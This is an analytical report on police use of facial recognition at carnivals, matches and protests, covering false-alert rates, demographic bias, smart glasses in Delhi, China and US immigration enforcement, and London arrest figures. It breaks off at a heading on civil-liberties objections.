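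Controlled tests can separate the effect of the software from that of the list, because the testers choose both. The laboratory's Corsight test used a list with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, and of men and women. At the lenient threshold of 40, Black women set off a false alert on 10.2% of their walks and white men on 0.35%. At 55, the laboratory judged the software equitable because the remaining differences were not statistically significant. But only three volunteers triggered any false alerts at that threshold, which is too few to show a difference even if there is one. A stricter threshold clearly makes wrongful stops rarer for everybody, but the test can't show that it removes the gap between groups.

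One Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts at threshold 55, and two other people set off one each. The laboratory reports an average rate of 0.83% for the 60 Black women, and only one of them had any false alerts, so she must have set one off on about half of her ten walks. At threshold 60 she was the only person who still set off false alerts, and she set off two. False alerts therefore don't fall on people at random each day. Someone who resembles a face on the list and commutes past the cameras may set off alerts repeatedly, even if the average rate is low.

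The Metropolitan Police relies on an earlier test of NEC's software, published in 2023. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge University research centre, the test found no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex at a threshold of 0.6 or above. The centre also cautioned about lower thresholds. The force ran every operation in its 2026 table at 0.64. Big Brother Watch (2023) read the same test as confirming race and sex biases that police can reduce by adjusting the settings. The two readings are compatible. The laboratory used the same 2022 volunteers in its tests of NEC's software, Corsight's software and the software behind Britain's national police database, so these tests are not fully independent.

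The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face-matching software, reported a similar pattern in 2019 after testing 189 algorithms. When comparing one photograph with another, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. When searching a database for a face, they produced more false matches for Black women. The gap varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate showed little difference. Products have improved a great deal since, so the study is more useful as evidence that police should test the product they buy than as a guide to how today's products perform.

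One common explanation is that developers train the network on too few pictures of some groups, so it learns fewer of the details that distinguish their members and gives different people in those groups similar lists of numbers. The British tests measured the gap but did not establish its cause.

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator.

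Police point out that an officer checks every alert. The check protected the 10 people wrongly flagged in London from arrest, but officers still spoke to six of them, each for under five minutes. Officers can also take a wrong match further, as they did in 2024 with Shaun Thompson, who told the BBC the encounter was "intimidating" and "aggressive".

### Searching the footage afterwards

Retrospective facial recognition reverses the live process. Police take one unknown face, such as that of someone involved in a fight at a festival, and search for it in a large database. The image may come from CCTV or a doorbell camera, as the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) explains. The software ranks the closest faces. French police can compare a face from footage with photographs in the TAJ, the national file on people involved in criminal cases.

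Without a threshold, the software always ranks someone first, even if the person in the still isn't in the database. Police can limit this by setting a threshold, a minimum similarity score below which the software returns nobody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the effect on the Cognitec software used to search the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. With no threshold, and with the right person among about 180,000 photographs, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The pictures were sharp and close up, and stills from a camera on a mast would do worse. The laboratory notes that police may need to set different thresholds for pictures of different quality.

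The software suggests the wrong person when the right one is missing from the database. At a threshold of 0.9, it returned nobody in such searches and found 91.9% of the people who were in the database. At 0.8 it found 99.0%, but suggested a wrong person in 2.7% of searches for people who weren't in the database. At 0.7 that figure was 32.6%. If police searched for 1,000 faces at 0.7 and half were in the database, the software would find about 499 of those 500 people. In 163 of the other 500 searches, it would suggest somebody who had nothing to do with the event.

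A person the software wrongly suggests may never have been near the event, and comes under suspicion only because police had photographed them before. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for volunteers who weren't in the database produced a wrong suggestion 0.04% of the time for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers, 5.5% for Black volunteers and 9.9% for Black women. Since the software usually suggests someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the picture, the people it wrongly suggests are mostly Asian people and Black women in the database. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the wrong suggestions, but the software then missed 17% of the Black men it should have found, compared with 1% of the Asian men.

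The laboratory also calculated who would wrongly come top of the list if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. White men, who make up about 69% of the arrests it used, would be 29% of the people wrongly suggested at 0.7. Asian men, at 7% of arrests, would be 27%, and Black women, at 1%, would be 9%. The laboratory stresses that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the software. Its test database held equal numbers from each group, so these shares would differ in a real one.

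The ICO learned of this only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The government had commissioned the testing two years before, in the winter of 2023, according to the Home Office's *Summary*.

The interior ministry, the Home Office, is replacing the old search with a new national service that will use an algorithm from the company Idemia. The Home Office says trained operators will decide whether a suggestion is a match, and an investigating officer will then follow the usual procedure. Checking the match is necessary but hard to do well. The software has already searched a huge collection for the closest face to the one in the picture, so a wrong suggestion is likely to be a good lookalike. Larger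 databases tend to produce better lookalikes. Investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as a ticket, a phone record or an alibi.

### Clothes, vehicles and routes

Investigators can search footage for a person even when it doesn't show their face clearly enough to recognise. Programs such as Briefcam detect people and vehicles in a recording and label them with features such as coat colour, whether someone is carrying a rucksack, type of car and direction of travel. An investigator can then search for, for example, everyone in a red top who passed the north gate between nine and ten, and watch a few minutes of clips instead of many hours of video. Number-plate readers are more precise, because a plate belongs to one vehicle.

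Clothing narrows a search much less, particularly at events. Suppose 50,000 people attend and 5% wear red. If the software correctly labels 90% of them and wrongly labels 2% of everybody else as wearing red, it returns 2,250 people in red and 950 who are not. At a football match where the home team plays in red, the search would be almost useless. Such a result does not identify anyone, but an investigator who also filters by time, place and the bag a person carried may be left with two or three people.

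To follow someone from camera to camera, software can convert an image of the person's whole body into a list of numbers, much as it does with a face, and look for similar people in the next camera's video. The list reflects mainly clothes and build, so it is useful for a few hours and much less useful once the person takes off a coat. Errors also add up with each change of camera. If the software picks the right person 90% of the time at each change and nobody checks its choices, the chance that it is still following the same person after five changes is 59%.

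This kind of search can lead to a name even without a name or a watchlist to start from. An investigator can trace a person in a green jacket from the stadium back to a car park and read the number plate, or back to a ticket barrier and ask the transport operator which card opened the gate.

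## What changes when the officer wears the camera?

An investigator tracing someone from camera to camera is limited to places that already have cameras. An officer wearing smart glasses takes the camera to the person, films from a few metres away and can act on an alert at once. The matching software works much as it does with fixed cameras, but the images are different and one officer decides where to point the camera.

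### From the lens to the alert

A small camera in the frame films whatever the officer faces. Glasses have no room for a large battery or a fast processor, so they usually send their pictures to the officer's phone. Police can then match the faces on a remote server or on the phone itself.

The Chinese glasses that Communications of the ACM described in 2018 relied on a remote database. A remote database lets police search any number of faces and keep the list current, but the officer depends on a mobile network that slows down as a crowd arrives. The glasses can be an ordinary consumer product. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) describes how two Harvard students identified strangers in 2024 with Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, the public face-search engine PimEyes and public databases, finding their names, workplaces and home addresses. The recognition happened elsewhere,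 so examining the glasses would not have revealed it.

For India's Republic Day parade in January 2026, Delhi Police planned to load the face database onto each officer's phone as an encrypted file and to work without an internet connection, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Delhi Police to Deploy AI Smart Glasses With Facial Recognition*. Rahul M (2026), in *Delhi Police To Use AI-Powered Smart Glasses For Republic Day 2026 Surveillance*, also describes offline databases on the phones. Official statements over the years have put Delhi's facial-recognition databases at between 20,000 and 350,000 records, according to Brut's *Why Is Delhi Police Using AI Surveillance At The Jantar Mantar Protest?*. Even the largest would fit easily on a phone. If the software describes each face with 512 four-byte numbers, a common format, 350,000 faces take up about 717 megabytes, or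 several minutes of video.

Offline matching avoids the network problem but creates others. The list on the phone is only as current as its last update, so someone police stopped looking for that morning can still set off an alert. Each phone also carries a copy of a criminal database, and if an officer loses the phone, only encryption protects the data.

The alert can appear in the lens or on the phone. In Delhi it appeared on the phone, so the officer had to look down to read it. If that takes three seconds, a person walking at a normal pace will have moved about four metres. A display in the lens lets the officer keep watching the person, but it leaves little space to compare two faces.

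A senior Delhi officer, Devesh Kumar Mahla, said in Firstpost's *Delhi Police to deploy AI-enabled smart glasses with facial recognition* (2026) that a green box around a face meant the person had no criminal involvement and a red box meant a criminal record. Both explanations overstate what the software can show. The box is also green for a wanted person the software fails to recognise and for an offender police have never photographed. A red box means only that the face resembles one in the database. Even when the match is correct, the record may be an old conviction, which is no reason to stop someone watching a parade.

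### What the camera can make out

A lens that covers a wide view shows each face in less detail. Suppose a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 80 degrees. Three metres away, the picture spans about five metres, and a face 16 centimetres wide takes up about 61 pixels. Ten metres away, the same face takes up 18 pixels, too few for reliable matching. A 30-degree lens would give the distant face 57 pixels, but the picture would span only about five metres there, so the officer would have to aim at people almost individually.

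The officer's head movements also blur the picture. If the head turns at 100 degrees per second in the evening, when the camera needs a fiftieth of a second to gather enough light, the picture smears by two degrees. That is about 40 pixels, or two-thirds of the width of a face three metres away. In bright sunshine, with an exposure of a thousandth of a second, the smear is about two pixels.

A passer-by also spends less time in view of the glasses than of a camera on a van, so the software has fewer frames in which to recognise their face. At 25 frames per second, a van camera records about 125 frames of someone who approaches for five seconds, while the glasses record about 12 during an officer's half-second glance, some of them blurred. The glasses would therefore tend to miss more wanted people than the same software on a van, although fewer frames also mean fewer chances of a false alert.

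Glasses have a clear optical advantage because they film faces from head height. A camera on a mast mostly films the tops of heads when people look down at their phones, while an officer can wait for someone to look up. Conditions are best during a conversation, when the person stands still a metre or two away. But by then the officer has already stopped the person, so the glasses work better for checking identity than for searching a moving crowd.

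The need to keep smart glasses light limits how long they run. Glasses used by police in the Chinese city of Tianjin weigh about 40 grams and last one and a half to two hours in continuous wear, according to BCCCI's *Smart glasses upgrading police efficiency* (2026), reprinted from the state-owned China Daily. Sensors in the arms put them on standby when the officer takes them off. An eight-hour carnival day would still take at least four full charges per officer.

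The independent tests described earlier used fixed cameras or still photographs, so they can't show how often glasses make mistakes in a crowd. The figures below for police glasses come from police, officials and the press.

### China

Railway police in the city of Zhengzhou wore face-matching glasses during the Lunar New Year travel rush of 2018. Chinese state media credited the glasses with finding seven wanted people and 26 travellers with false identity papers. A station entrance suits the technology because passengers approach the officer a few at a time. But without the number of passengers scanned or wrongly stopped, these figures don't show how accurate the glasses were.

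By 2026 police in several Chinese cities were using smart glasses, mainly for traffic. At one Tianjin school, parents register their number plates, and officers use the glasses to pick out the cars that may stop outside. In Jinyun county, the glasses reportedly make traffic police about 300% more efficient at checking vehicles. In Haikou, traffic police can receive an alert within 30 seconds of identifying something, according to BCCCI. That is fast enough for a lorry at a checkpoint, but a pedestrian walks about 40 metres in that time and could easily disappear into a festival crowd.

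A Tianjin police official said the glasses' recognition accuracy was over 95%. No test is cited for the claim, and it appears next to a description of how the glasses read objects, signs and number plates, so it may not refer to faces. If it does mean that the software is wrong about one face in 20, an officer who scanned 2,000 people would get about 100 wrong results.

In Tianjin, police used the glasses to identify an elderly man who could not tell them his name or address, and had him home with his family within 20 minutes. This use is appealing, but it suggests that police can also use the glasses to identify people they have no reason to suspect. Unless his relatives had already reported him missing, he must have been in a database of ordinary residents, which would let police identify other people in the street the same way.

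There is little evidence about using the glasses in crowds. A Tianjin officer said they work with drones during large security operations and busy holidays, but gave no results.

### Delhi's parade and the 60% threshold

The Delhi announcement described how the glasses worked in unusual detail but gave much less detail about the purchase. Firstpost reported that police had bought an "adequate number" of glasses and would not disclose the cost. The Morning Standard's *AI specs to scan suspects with speed* (2026) reported that a few dozen of the about 10,000 officers on duty were to wear them. AjnaLens, an Indian company, made the glasses. Police showed them to the press four days before the parade.

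Mahla said the software could match a photograph taken 20 years earlier, and that masks, caps, make-up and beards would not defeat it. The easiest way to make software tolerate such changes is to lower the match threshold, but then it wrongly matches more lookalikes. He also said thermal imaging would help officers find metal objects and concealed weapons. A thermal camera measures surface temperature, so at best it shows a cooler patch where something blocks body heat. That could be a knife or a water bottle, and a thick January coat can hide the patch.

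The software flagged anyone whose similarity score passed 60%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. That score is a position on the manufacturer's scale, not a 60% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, 60 was a strict setting for Corsight's software, while even 0.7 was a lenient one for Cognitec's.

Suppose Delhi's glasses scanned 50,000 faces against a list of 18,000, the list size in the laboratory's Corsight estimates. If a score of 60 on Delhi's scale is as strict as 60 on Corsight's, officers would get two or three false alerts. If it is only as strict as Corsight's 45, they would get about 60 false alerts. Nobody could judge the threshold unless police published its rates of false alerts and missed detections with that list and those glasses.

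Delhi Police have also used a different threshold. Brut reports that, in reply to a freedom-of-information request in 2022, they said they treated a score of 80% as a positive match. The glasses may have had a looser standard, or the two products may use different scales.

After the parade, Security Today's *How AI smart glasses with colour-coded alerts strengthened Delhi Police security* credited the glasses with making the event safer. To support that claim, police would need to show how many faces the officers scanned, how many alerts they received and how many of those led to a wanted person.

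### The protest at Jantar Mantar

Officers were next seen in smart glasses at a student protest over leaked exam papers, which began in June 2026 at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site. Accounts disagree about what the glasses could do. Rahim (2026), an opposition member of parliament, alleges in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* that officers wore AjnaLens glasses that compared protesters' faces with an undisclosed database in real time. Rahim cites police procurement records, which can show that the force bought the glasses but not that officers used them at the protest.

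Press reports mention a different product. Brut identified the glasses in footage from the site as Meta's and said police had not explained how officers used them. Rebelo (2026) reported in *First a prankster, now a policeman* that a senior officer wore smart glasses there on 20 July. Pahwa wrote in *Protest Surveillance* that their capabilities were unclear. Both accounts could be true because different officers may have worn different glasses. In August the Supreme Court agreed to hear Rahim's petition, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest*.

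Police told the court that they had used facial recognition at the site only to find people with criminal records, and that it had identified 2,873 of them between 20 and 26 July, according to Bar and Bench's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* reports that official records were checked for 205 of those people, and at least 25 were in Delhi prisons on the days when the software placed them at the protest. If the prison records are right, at least 12% of the matches checked were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because the check could expose an error only when the person had been in prison at the time. Police also had fixed units and a camera van at the site, so these errors can't be attributed to the glasses, but they do make it harder to accept a Delhi threshold without evidence.

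### Plans and purchases away from events

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is exploring smart glasses that would "supplement" the phone app Mobile Fortify, an official told 404 Media (*ICE Plans to Develop Own Smart Glasses*). Immigration agents already use the app to photograph a face and search for it in government databases, one of which holds more than 270 million biometric records. Illinois and Chicago, which are suing over the practice, say agents used the app more than 100,000 times between June 2025 and January 2026, according to *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech* (Gioino, 2026).

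The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, asked for $7.5 million for a package of technologies that includes prototype smart glasses, with delivery planned for September 2027. A spokesperson said the department had committed no federal funds to smart glasses.

Mobile Fortify also shows how much such glasses could differ from a watchlist system. London's van checks faces against a list of about 18,000 chosen people and deletes the data of everyone else. Mobile Fortify searches hundreds of millions of records and is meant to name whoever stands in front of it. A list 15,000 times as long contains many more lookalikes, so the app needs far stricter matching. However, a deliberate close-up gives the software a better picture than a passing glance does.

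Some immigration agents already wear Meta's glasses instead of waiting for official ones. Reporters have seen them in at least six states, according to Gioino. 404 Media's *Border Patrol Agent Recorded Raid with Meta’s Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* describes an agent who filmed a raid with the recording light on, although the department bans officers from recording with personal devices. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation has requested the agency's records on agents' use of the glasses.

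Purchase records show that two Florida sheriffs' offices bought Meta glasses, according to Miami New Times' *Florida cops are quietly using Meta smart glasses*. Okeechobee County bought six pairs in October 2024 and says its computer technicians use them to show colleagues a fault at another site. Broward County bought several pairs in May 2025 for an undercover unit that investigates crimes against children online. It declined to describe their use or release a policy. Neither purchase shows that the offices use face matching, and Okeechobee's explanation is plausible. But officers could wear the same glasses at a parade without any new purchase.

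Consumer glasses also bring the manufacturer into police work. The journalist Julia Lindblom told Rebelo that asking the built-in assistant a question can make the glasses capture and transmit sound or pictures. She had earlier reported that workers at a Meta contractor in Nairobi came across intimate recordings from customers' glasses. If an officer asked the assistant about something in a crowd, footage of bystanders could also leave police control.

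The Dutch national police began a more modest trial in 2020, with Vuzix Blade glasses that showed information to patrol officers, according to BCCCI. Giving an officer an address or a translation does not require searching anyone's face, so this use raises few of the objections below.

### Compared with a marked van

Police can put signs on the approaches to a facial recognition van and publish its location, so a person who objects can take another street. An officer wearing smart glasses moves around, so there is no fixed zone to mark. The organisers could put a notice at the gate saying that some officers may scan faces, but it would apply to the whole site for the whole day, and anyone who wanted to avoid the scan would have to miss the event. People going to a ticketed match could at least be told before they pay, but many people at a protest or street carnival would learn of the scanning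 on arrival or not at all.

Recording with smart glasses is also hard to notice. ThePrint's *Why Delhi Police photographers at Cockroach Party protest wore orange vests* (2026) reported that the camera staff at an earlier protest at Jantar Mantar wore orange vests that identified them as police. On Meta's glasses, the main sign of recording is a small light on the frame. Meta says that the light comes on whenever someone captures content and that tampering with it disables the camera. But Kimery's *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera* (2026) reported that the glasses' AI can analyse what the camera sees without turning the light on. PetaPixel's *US Police Warn Meta Smart Glasses Could Be a Security Threat* (2026) reported that officers from Maine to California have warned that members of the public could use such glasses to film them covertly.

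A camera van scans everyone who passes, while an officer in glasses decides whom to look at. That choice can skew the results even if the software treats everyone alike. Suppose one person in 100 is wanted in each of two groups, and an officer scans 1,000 people from the first group and 500 from the second. If the software makes no mistakes, it will find about ten wanted people in the first group and five in the second. The arrest figures would make the first group look twice as criminal, which might lead officers to watch it even more closely. Police could detect the pattern only by recording whom the officer scanned, which means keeping some data about people who set off no alert.

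Police can answer that officers have always chosen whom to watch, and that a scan can spare someone a stop. Mahla presented the Delhi glasses as a way to check faces without holding people up. That helps people whom an officer would otherwise have asked for papers. But a stop takes minutes and a glance less than a second, so officers would probably scan many people they would never have stopped.

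Officers already film at close range with body-worn cameras. Glasses may give courts a better record of an encounter, because the picture doesn't shift when the officer bends or turns. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an American privacy group, told Miami New Times that the difference is accountability, since the glasses look ordinary and people can easily miss the recording light. Marking the glasses clearly and storing their footage under the same rules as body-worn camera footage would address much of that concern. The objection to face matching would remain, and it would apply equally to a body-worn camera connected to the same software.

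Glasses also keep an officer's hands free to hold back a crowd or help someone who has fallen. Gioino points out that an agent using Mobile Fortify has to hold up a phone. This is awkward for the agent, but it also warns people that someone is photographing them, which glasses would not do.

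## What has live facial recognition at carnivals and matches produced?

Police have published few figures on smart glasses, but British forces have recorded results from facial recognition cameras at events for a decade. The early results were very poor.

### Cardiff, June 2017

South Wales Police used live facial recognition when Cardiff hosted the Champions League final between Real Madrid and Juventus. The software compared faces in the city with custody photographs and raised 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were correct and 2,297 were false, according to BBC News' *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*. About 93% of the alerts were therefore false, though press reports usually say 92%. The chief constable, Matt Jukes, said officers took no action on the false alerts and arrested nobody wrongly.

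If each of the roughly 170,000 people in Cardiff for the match had passed a camera once, the software would have wrongly flagged one person in 74 and correctly flagged one in about 980. At Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged one face in about 293,000 and correctly flagged one in about 1,300. The rate of correct alerts was therefore roughly the same as in Cardiff, but false alerts had almost disappeared.

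South Wales Police said its system's accuracy had kept improving since the final, according to Police Professional's *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match'*. Accuracy also depends on the threshold for an alert. The 2023 laboratory test of NEC's software found no false alerts at the Metropolitan Police's setting of 0.64 or above, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. Pete Fussey, a professor who studies police surveillance, disputes how much that test can show. Forces changed their software, watchlists and cameras over the same years, so the published counts can't separate the effect of better software from the effect of a stricter threshold.

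### Notting Hill Carnival, 2016 to 2025

London's police force first tried live facial recognition at the 2016 Carnival, where it produced one alert, which was false. In 2017, 95 of the 96 alerts were false. Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* gives these figures and those for 2025.

| Event | Alerts | False alerts | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
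| Carnival 2016 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Cardiff final 2017 | 2,470 | 2,297 | 93% |
| Carnival 2017 | 96 | 95 | 99% |
| Carnival 2025 | 98 | 2 | 2% |
| Carnival 2026 | 221 | 1 | 0.5% |

In 2019, Fussey co-published a review of ten London trials, and the force disputed his interpretation of the accuracy figures. Sir Mark Rowley, who later became commissioner, has since conceded that the algorithm used at the two Carnivals was limited and that the trials did not build public confidence, according to SAN's *UK police deploy facial recognition at London's Notting Hill Carnival*.

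The cameras returned to Carnival in 2025, when they were already routine elsewhere in London. The force ran 23 operations in 2023 and 231 in 2025, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the force to stop using the technology.

Police put the cameras on the approaches to the event, not inside it. They were looking for people marked as wanted on the national police computer, missing people, and people under court orders to prevent sexual harm, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met appeals for public's help to keep Carnival safe in 2025* (2025).

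Afterwards the force reported in *Carnival sees a reduction in serious violence as officers make 528 arrests* that live facial recognition had produced 97 alerts at two sites, leading to 61 of the weekend's 528 arrests. It later put the number of people identified at 98. Sixteen of the 61 arrests were for violence-related offences, and one of those suspects was alleged to have stabbed someone five times with a machete. Thirteen were for offences involving violence against women and girls. Four people were wanted on recall to prison, including one whom police had been seeking since 2015. Officers also stopped 30 registered sex offenders, arrested one for breaching an order and found a knife on another.

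The force had good reason to publicise these serious cases, but they cover only about 35 of the 61 arrests, even if none of the categories overlap. In its announcement, the force did not explain the other 26 or more arrests or mention finding any missing person.

### The 2026 Carnival

In 2026 the force doubled the number of sites to four and ran them for about 71 hours in total over the two days. The totals below are sums of the Metropolitan Police deployment record's entries for each site on each day.

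| Site | Camera time | Faces (estimate) | Alerts | Arrests | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kensington Park Road | 16 h 11 min | 106,500 | 83 | 47 | 29 |
| Kilburn Lane | 18 h 46 min | 76,600 | 77 | 48 | 27 |
| Bishops Bridge Road | 17 h 41 min | 61,000 | 32 | 17 | 11 |
| Queensway | 18 h 44 min | 48,600 | 29 | 17 | 9 |
| Total | 71 h 22 min | 292,700 | 221 | 129 | 76 |

The force recorded one alert as false and could not confirm another. The remaining alerts had outcomes other than arrest or "no action". The Metropolitan Police press statement gives slightly lower totals of 214 alerts and 121 arrests out of 636. The two sources may count people differently, for example if someone set off alerts at two sites, but the gap is too small to affect the comparisons below.

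Around two million people attend Carnival, according to SAN. The cameras scanned at most about one in seven of them, since the face count includes people who passed a camera more than once.

Officers stopped 86 registered sex offenders after alerts and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. They checked the other 79 and let them go unless they were wanted for something else. These checks probably account for most of the 93 alerts that, by the press statement's figures, did not lead to an arrest. "No action" therefore usually means that the software correctly recognised someone who had done nothing that called for an arrest, and rarely that it was wrong. Whether police should stop such people on their way to a street party is a separate question.

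The Carnival watchlist held 18,749 faces on the Sunday and 18,681 on the Monday. The list for an ordinary operation in Croydon two days before Carnival had 18,529, and the list for another at Waterloo two days after it had 18,460. Garbett argues that the force mostly adds names to a standing list instead of building a new one for each place. The sizes fit that view but don't prove it, because lists of similar length could contain different people. If Garbett is right, most of the people police were looking for at Carnival had no known connection with it.

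Carnival's arrest rate was also ordinary. The cameras led to one arrest for every 33 minutes that a site was running, compared with one every 35 minutes in the Croydon pilot, which used cameras on lampposts. On three weekdays in Brixton in 2026 (a Friday in February, a Thursday in May and a Friday in July), the force made 43 arrests in just under 20 hours, or one every 28 minutes. Carnival produced more arrests than other operations mainly because police ran four sites all day for two days.

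### Matches, a protest and the stadium gate

London police have also used the cameras at football matches, with much smaller results. The 2026 record includes Arsenal against Chelsea on 6 September and Millwall against West Ham on 19 September. It also lists an event operation on 22 February at two sites beside Tottenham Hotspur's stadium, presumably for a home match.

| Event | Faces (estimate) | Alerts | Arrests |
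|---|---|---|---|
| Tottenham, 22 February | 33,300 | 6 | 3 |
| Arsenal v Chelsea | 10,500 | 6 | 0 |
| Millwall v West Ham | 7,200 | 6 | 3 |

At the three matches, none of the 18 alerts was recorded as false, and police made six arrests in about 14 hours of camera time. That is one arrest every 2 hours 20 minutes, about a quarter of the rate at Carnival. The rate may be lower because fewer people on the watchlist go to matches, or because supporters arrive in a rush before kick-off, giving police fewer chances to spot them. Three matches are too few to tell which explanation is right. The record doesn't list offences, so it is unclear whether any of the six arrests was related to football.

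The force first used live facial recognition at a protest in mid-May 2026, at the "Unite the Kingdom" march, according to Statewatch's *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). This was probably the operation that the force's record lists at King's Cross on 16 May, when officers scanned about 13,000 faces and made three arrests.

Statewatch also reports that 1.7 million scans in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026. That can't be right for the whole force, since the force's record lists 112 arrests in January alone. The same article cites The Guardian's figures for Essex, where police made 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans in 2024 and 2025. That is one arrest per 18,800 scans, compared with one per 2,300 at the 2026 Carnival, so one force's results are a poor guide to another's.

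These results are an even poorer guide to international tournaments such as the 2026 World Cup in North America or the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, where the hosts' police use different lists, software and laws. At such events, "facial recognition" can also mean an identity check at the ticket gate. A spectator uploads a photograph when buying a ticket, and a camera at the turnstile checks that the same person has arrived. If a gate fails to recognise 1% of 60,000 spectators, 600 people wait for a steward to check their tickets, and none of them comes under suspicion. Police watchlists cover people who never agreed to take part, and an error can lead to a police stop. The two systems would merge if police gave the venue a watchlist to run at its gates, so it matters who supplies the photographs and who receives the alerts.

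### What an arrest count shows

Arrests are the main argument for the cameras. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports, using the force's figures, that the technology helped the Metropolitan Police make roughly 2,500 arrests between January 2024 and May 2026, some for alleged violence or sexual offences. In BBC News' *More than 700 arrests from live facial recognition*, Rowley called it a "game-changing tool" and said that 50 of those arrested in 2025 up to that point were registered sex offenders in breach of their conditions. According to the Metropolitan Police, more than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls, and none of the 962 followed a false alert.

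By October 2025 the force had made more than 1,400 arrests with the technology and had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the people arrested. In Croydon it charged or cautioned 193 of the 249 people arrested between the start of 2024 and January 2026, or 78%. These high proportions make it hard to dismiss the arrests as trivial or mistaken. Some of the others may have been wanted on recall to prison or for missing a court date, and so needed no new charge.

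There are no comparable figures for Carnival. In reply to a freedom-of-information request about the 2025 event, the Metropolitan Police said that it had taken action against everyone arrested, that this could change, and that its published tables did not yet record the type of crime. "Action" can cover much less than a charge. According to the London Assembly, Garbett was still asking the mayor in December 2025 for arrests, charges and cautions by offence, after being told that the volume of data had prevented an earlier answer. The force's final statement on the 2026 Carnival listed the kinds of offence behind all 636 arrests but did not separate out the 121.

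Even a complete list of charges would not show how many of these people police would have caught anyway. The man wanted since 2015 had avoided arrest for ten years, so he would very likely still be free without the camera. Someone who missed a court hearing the week before and still lived at the address on file might have been arrested within days anyway, but each counts as one arrest. Suppose police would have found half of the 121 people within three months without the cameras. The operation then caught about 60 people who would otherwise have stayed free for more than three months, and caught the other 60 sooner. Catching someone sooner is useful, particularly if he is violent, but less valuable than catching someone who would never have been found.

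Matt Ward, who commanded the 2025 operation, said that without the technology the people it identified would probably have gone unnoticed in the crowds. That is plausible, but they might still have been arrested at another time or place, and the force has no comparison group to show how many would have been. Comparing events with and without cameras is also difficult, partly because the force's policy does not require officers to record decisions not to use them.

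An arrest count also doesn't show how many wanted people came. If 130 people on the watchlist walked past the cameras at Carnival, 121 arrests would be an excellent result. If 600 did, the software missed most of them or officers failed to reach them in time. And if the publicity persuaded wanted people to stay away, the cameras may have done some good that the arrest count doesn't include.

### The cost in officers

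The force argues that live facial recognition makes officers more productive and leads to more arrests than the same resources would achieve without it. Testing that claim requires knowing how many officers worked at each operation. The force told Garbett that it could not give exact figures because the operations were "dynamic". The Metropolitan Police refused a freedom-of-information request, saying that revealing how many officers it typically uses would harm policing.

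The cost is not much clearer. The mayor told Garbett that the force does not collate specific costs, because it uses the technology to support wider operations, and that the force had never submitted a business case. In 2023 the force estimated that software and hardware had cost £500,000 by then.

The time spent per arrest depends heavily on the missing number of officers. With 20 officers at each Carnival site, the 121 arrests would have taken about 12 officer-hours each, and with 50, about 29. Either might be less time than officers would spend knocking on doors to find someone who has moved house, but the force would have to publish figures for both methods to show it.

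Garbett also reports that in 2025 the force made 1,130 arrests with the cameras and stopped another 925 people without taking further action. It is not required to give those people a record of the stop. Some of these stops were presumably compliance checks like those officers made on sex offenders at Carnival.

### Whether violence fell because of it

The police point to a drop in serious violence. There were seven stabbings at Carnival in 2022 and eight in each of the next two years, according to The Independent. The force counted four stabbings or slashings in 2025. The 2026 total is either two or four. The force reported two knife assaults in both its Sunday and Monday updates, and it is unclear whether Monday's figure covers both days. IBTimes UK's *Notting Hill Carnival Sees 636 Arrests* (2026) gives a total of two.

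Violence probably did fall, since chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. If the risk had been the same at all five Carnivals, the last two would have had this small a share of the attacks about 7% of the time, assuming four attacks in 2026, or about 2% of the time, assuming two. But the cameras arrived alongside several other measures. In 2025 police also had knife arches at key entrances, extra search powers and more than 7,000 officers on each day. In 2026 they obtained bail conditions banning more than 330 people from attending, and raided addresses linked to a gang suspected of robbing festival-goers.

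Weapons are one of the few results that can be traced to a tactic. Police found 68 weapons, including a handgun, through stop and search at the 2026 Carnival, and two knives through facial recognition in 2025. The figures come from different years, and they don't measure prevention, since arresting a violent man on his way in may prevent an attack even if officers find no knife. But they suggest that much of the disarming did not depend on facial recognition.

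Arrest totals are a weak measure of violence because they rise with police effort. Officers made 275 arrests at the 2023 Carnival and 467 in 2025, not counting the 61 from facial recognition. Claire Smart, who commanded the 2026 operation, credited the fall in violence to proactive policing and to the organisers, who had taken over crowd-safety jobs that officers used to do.

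## What do civil-liberties bodies object to, and how do the arguments hold up?

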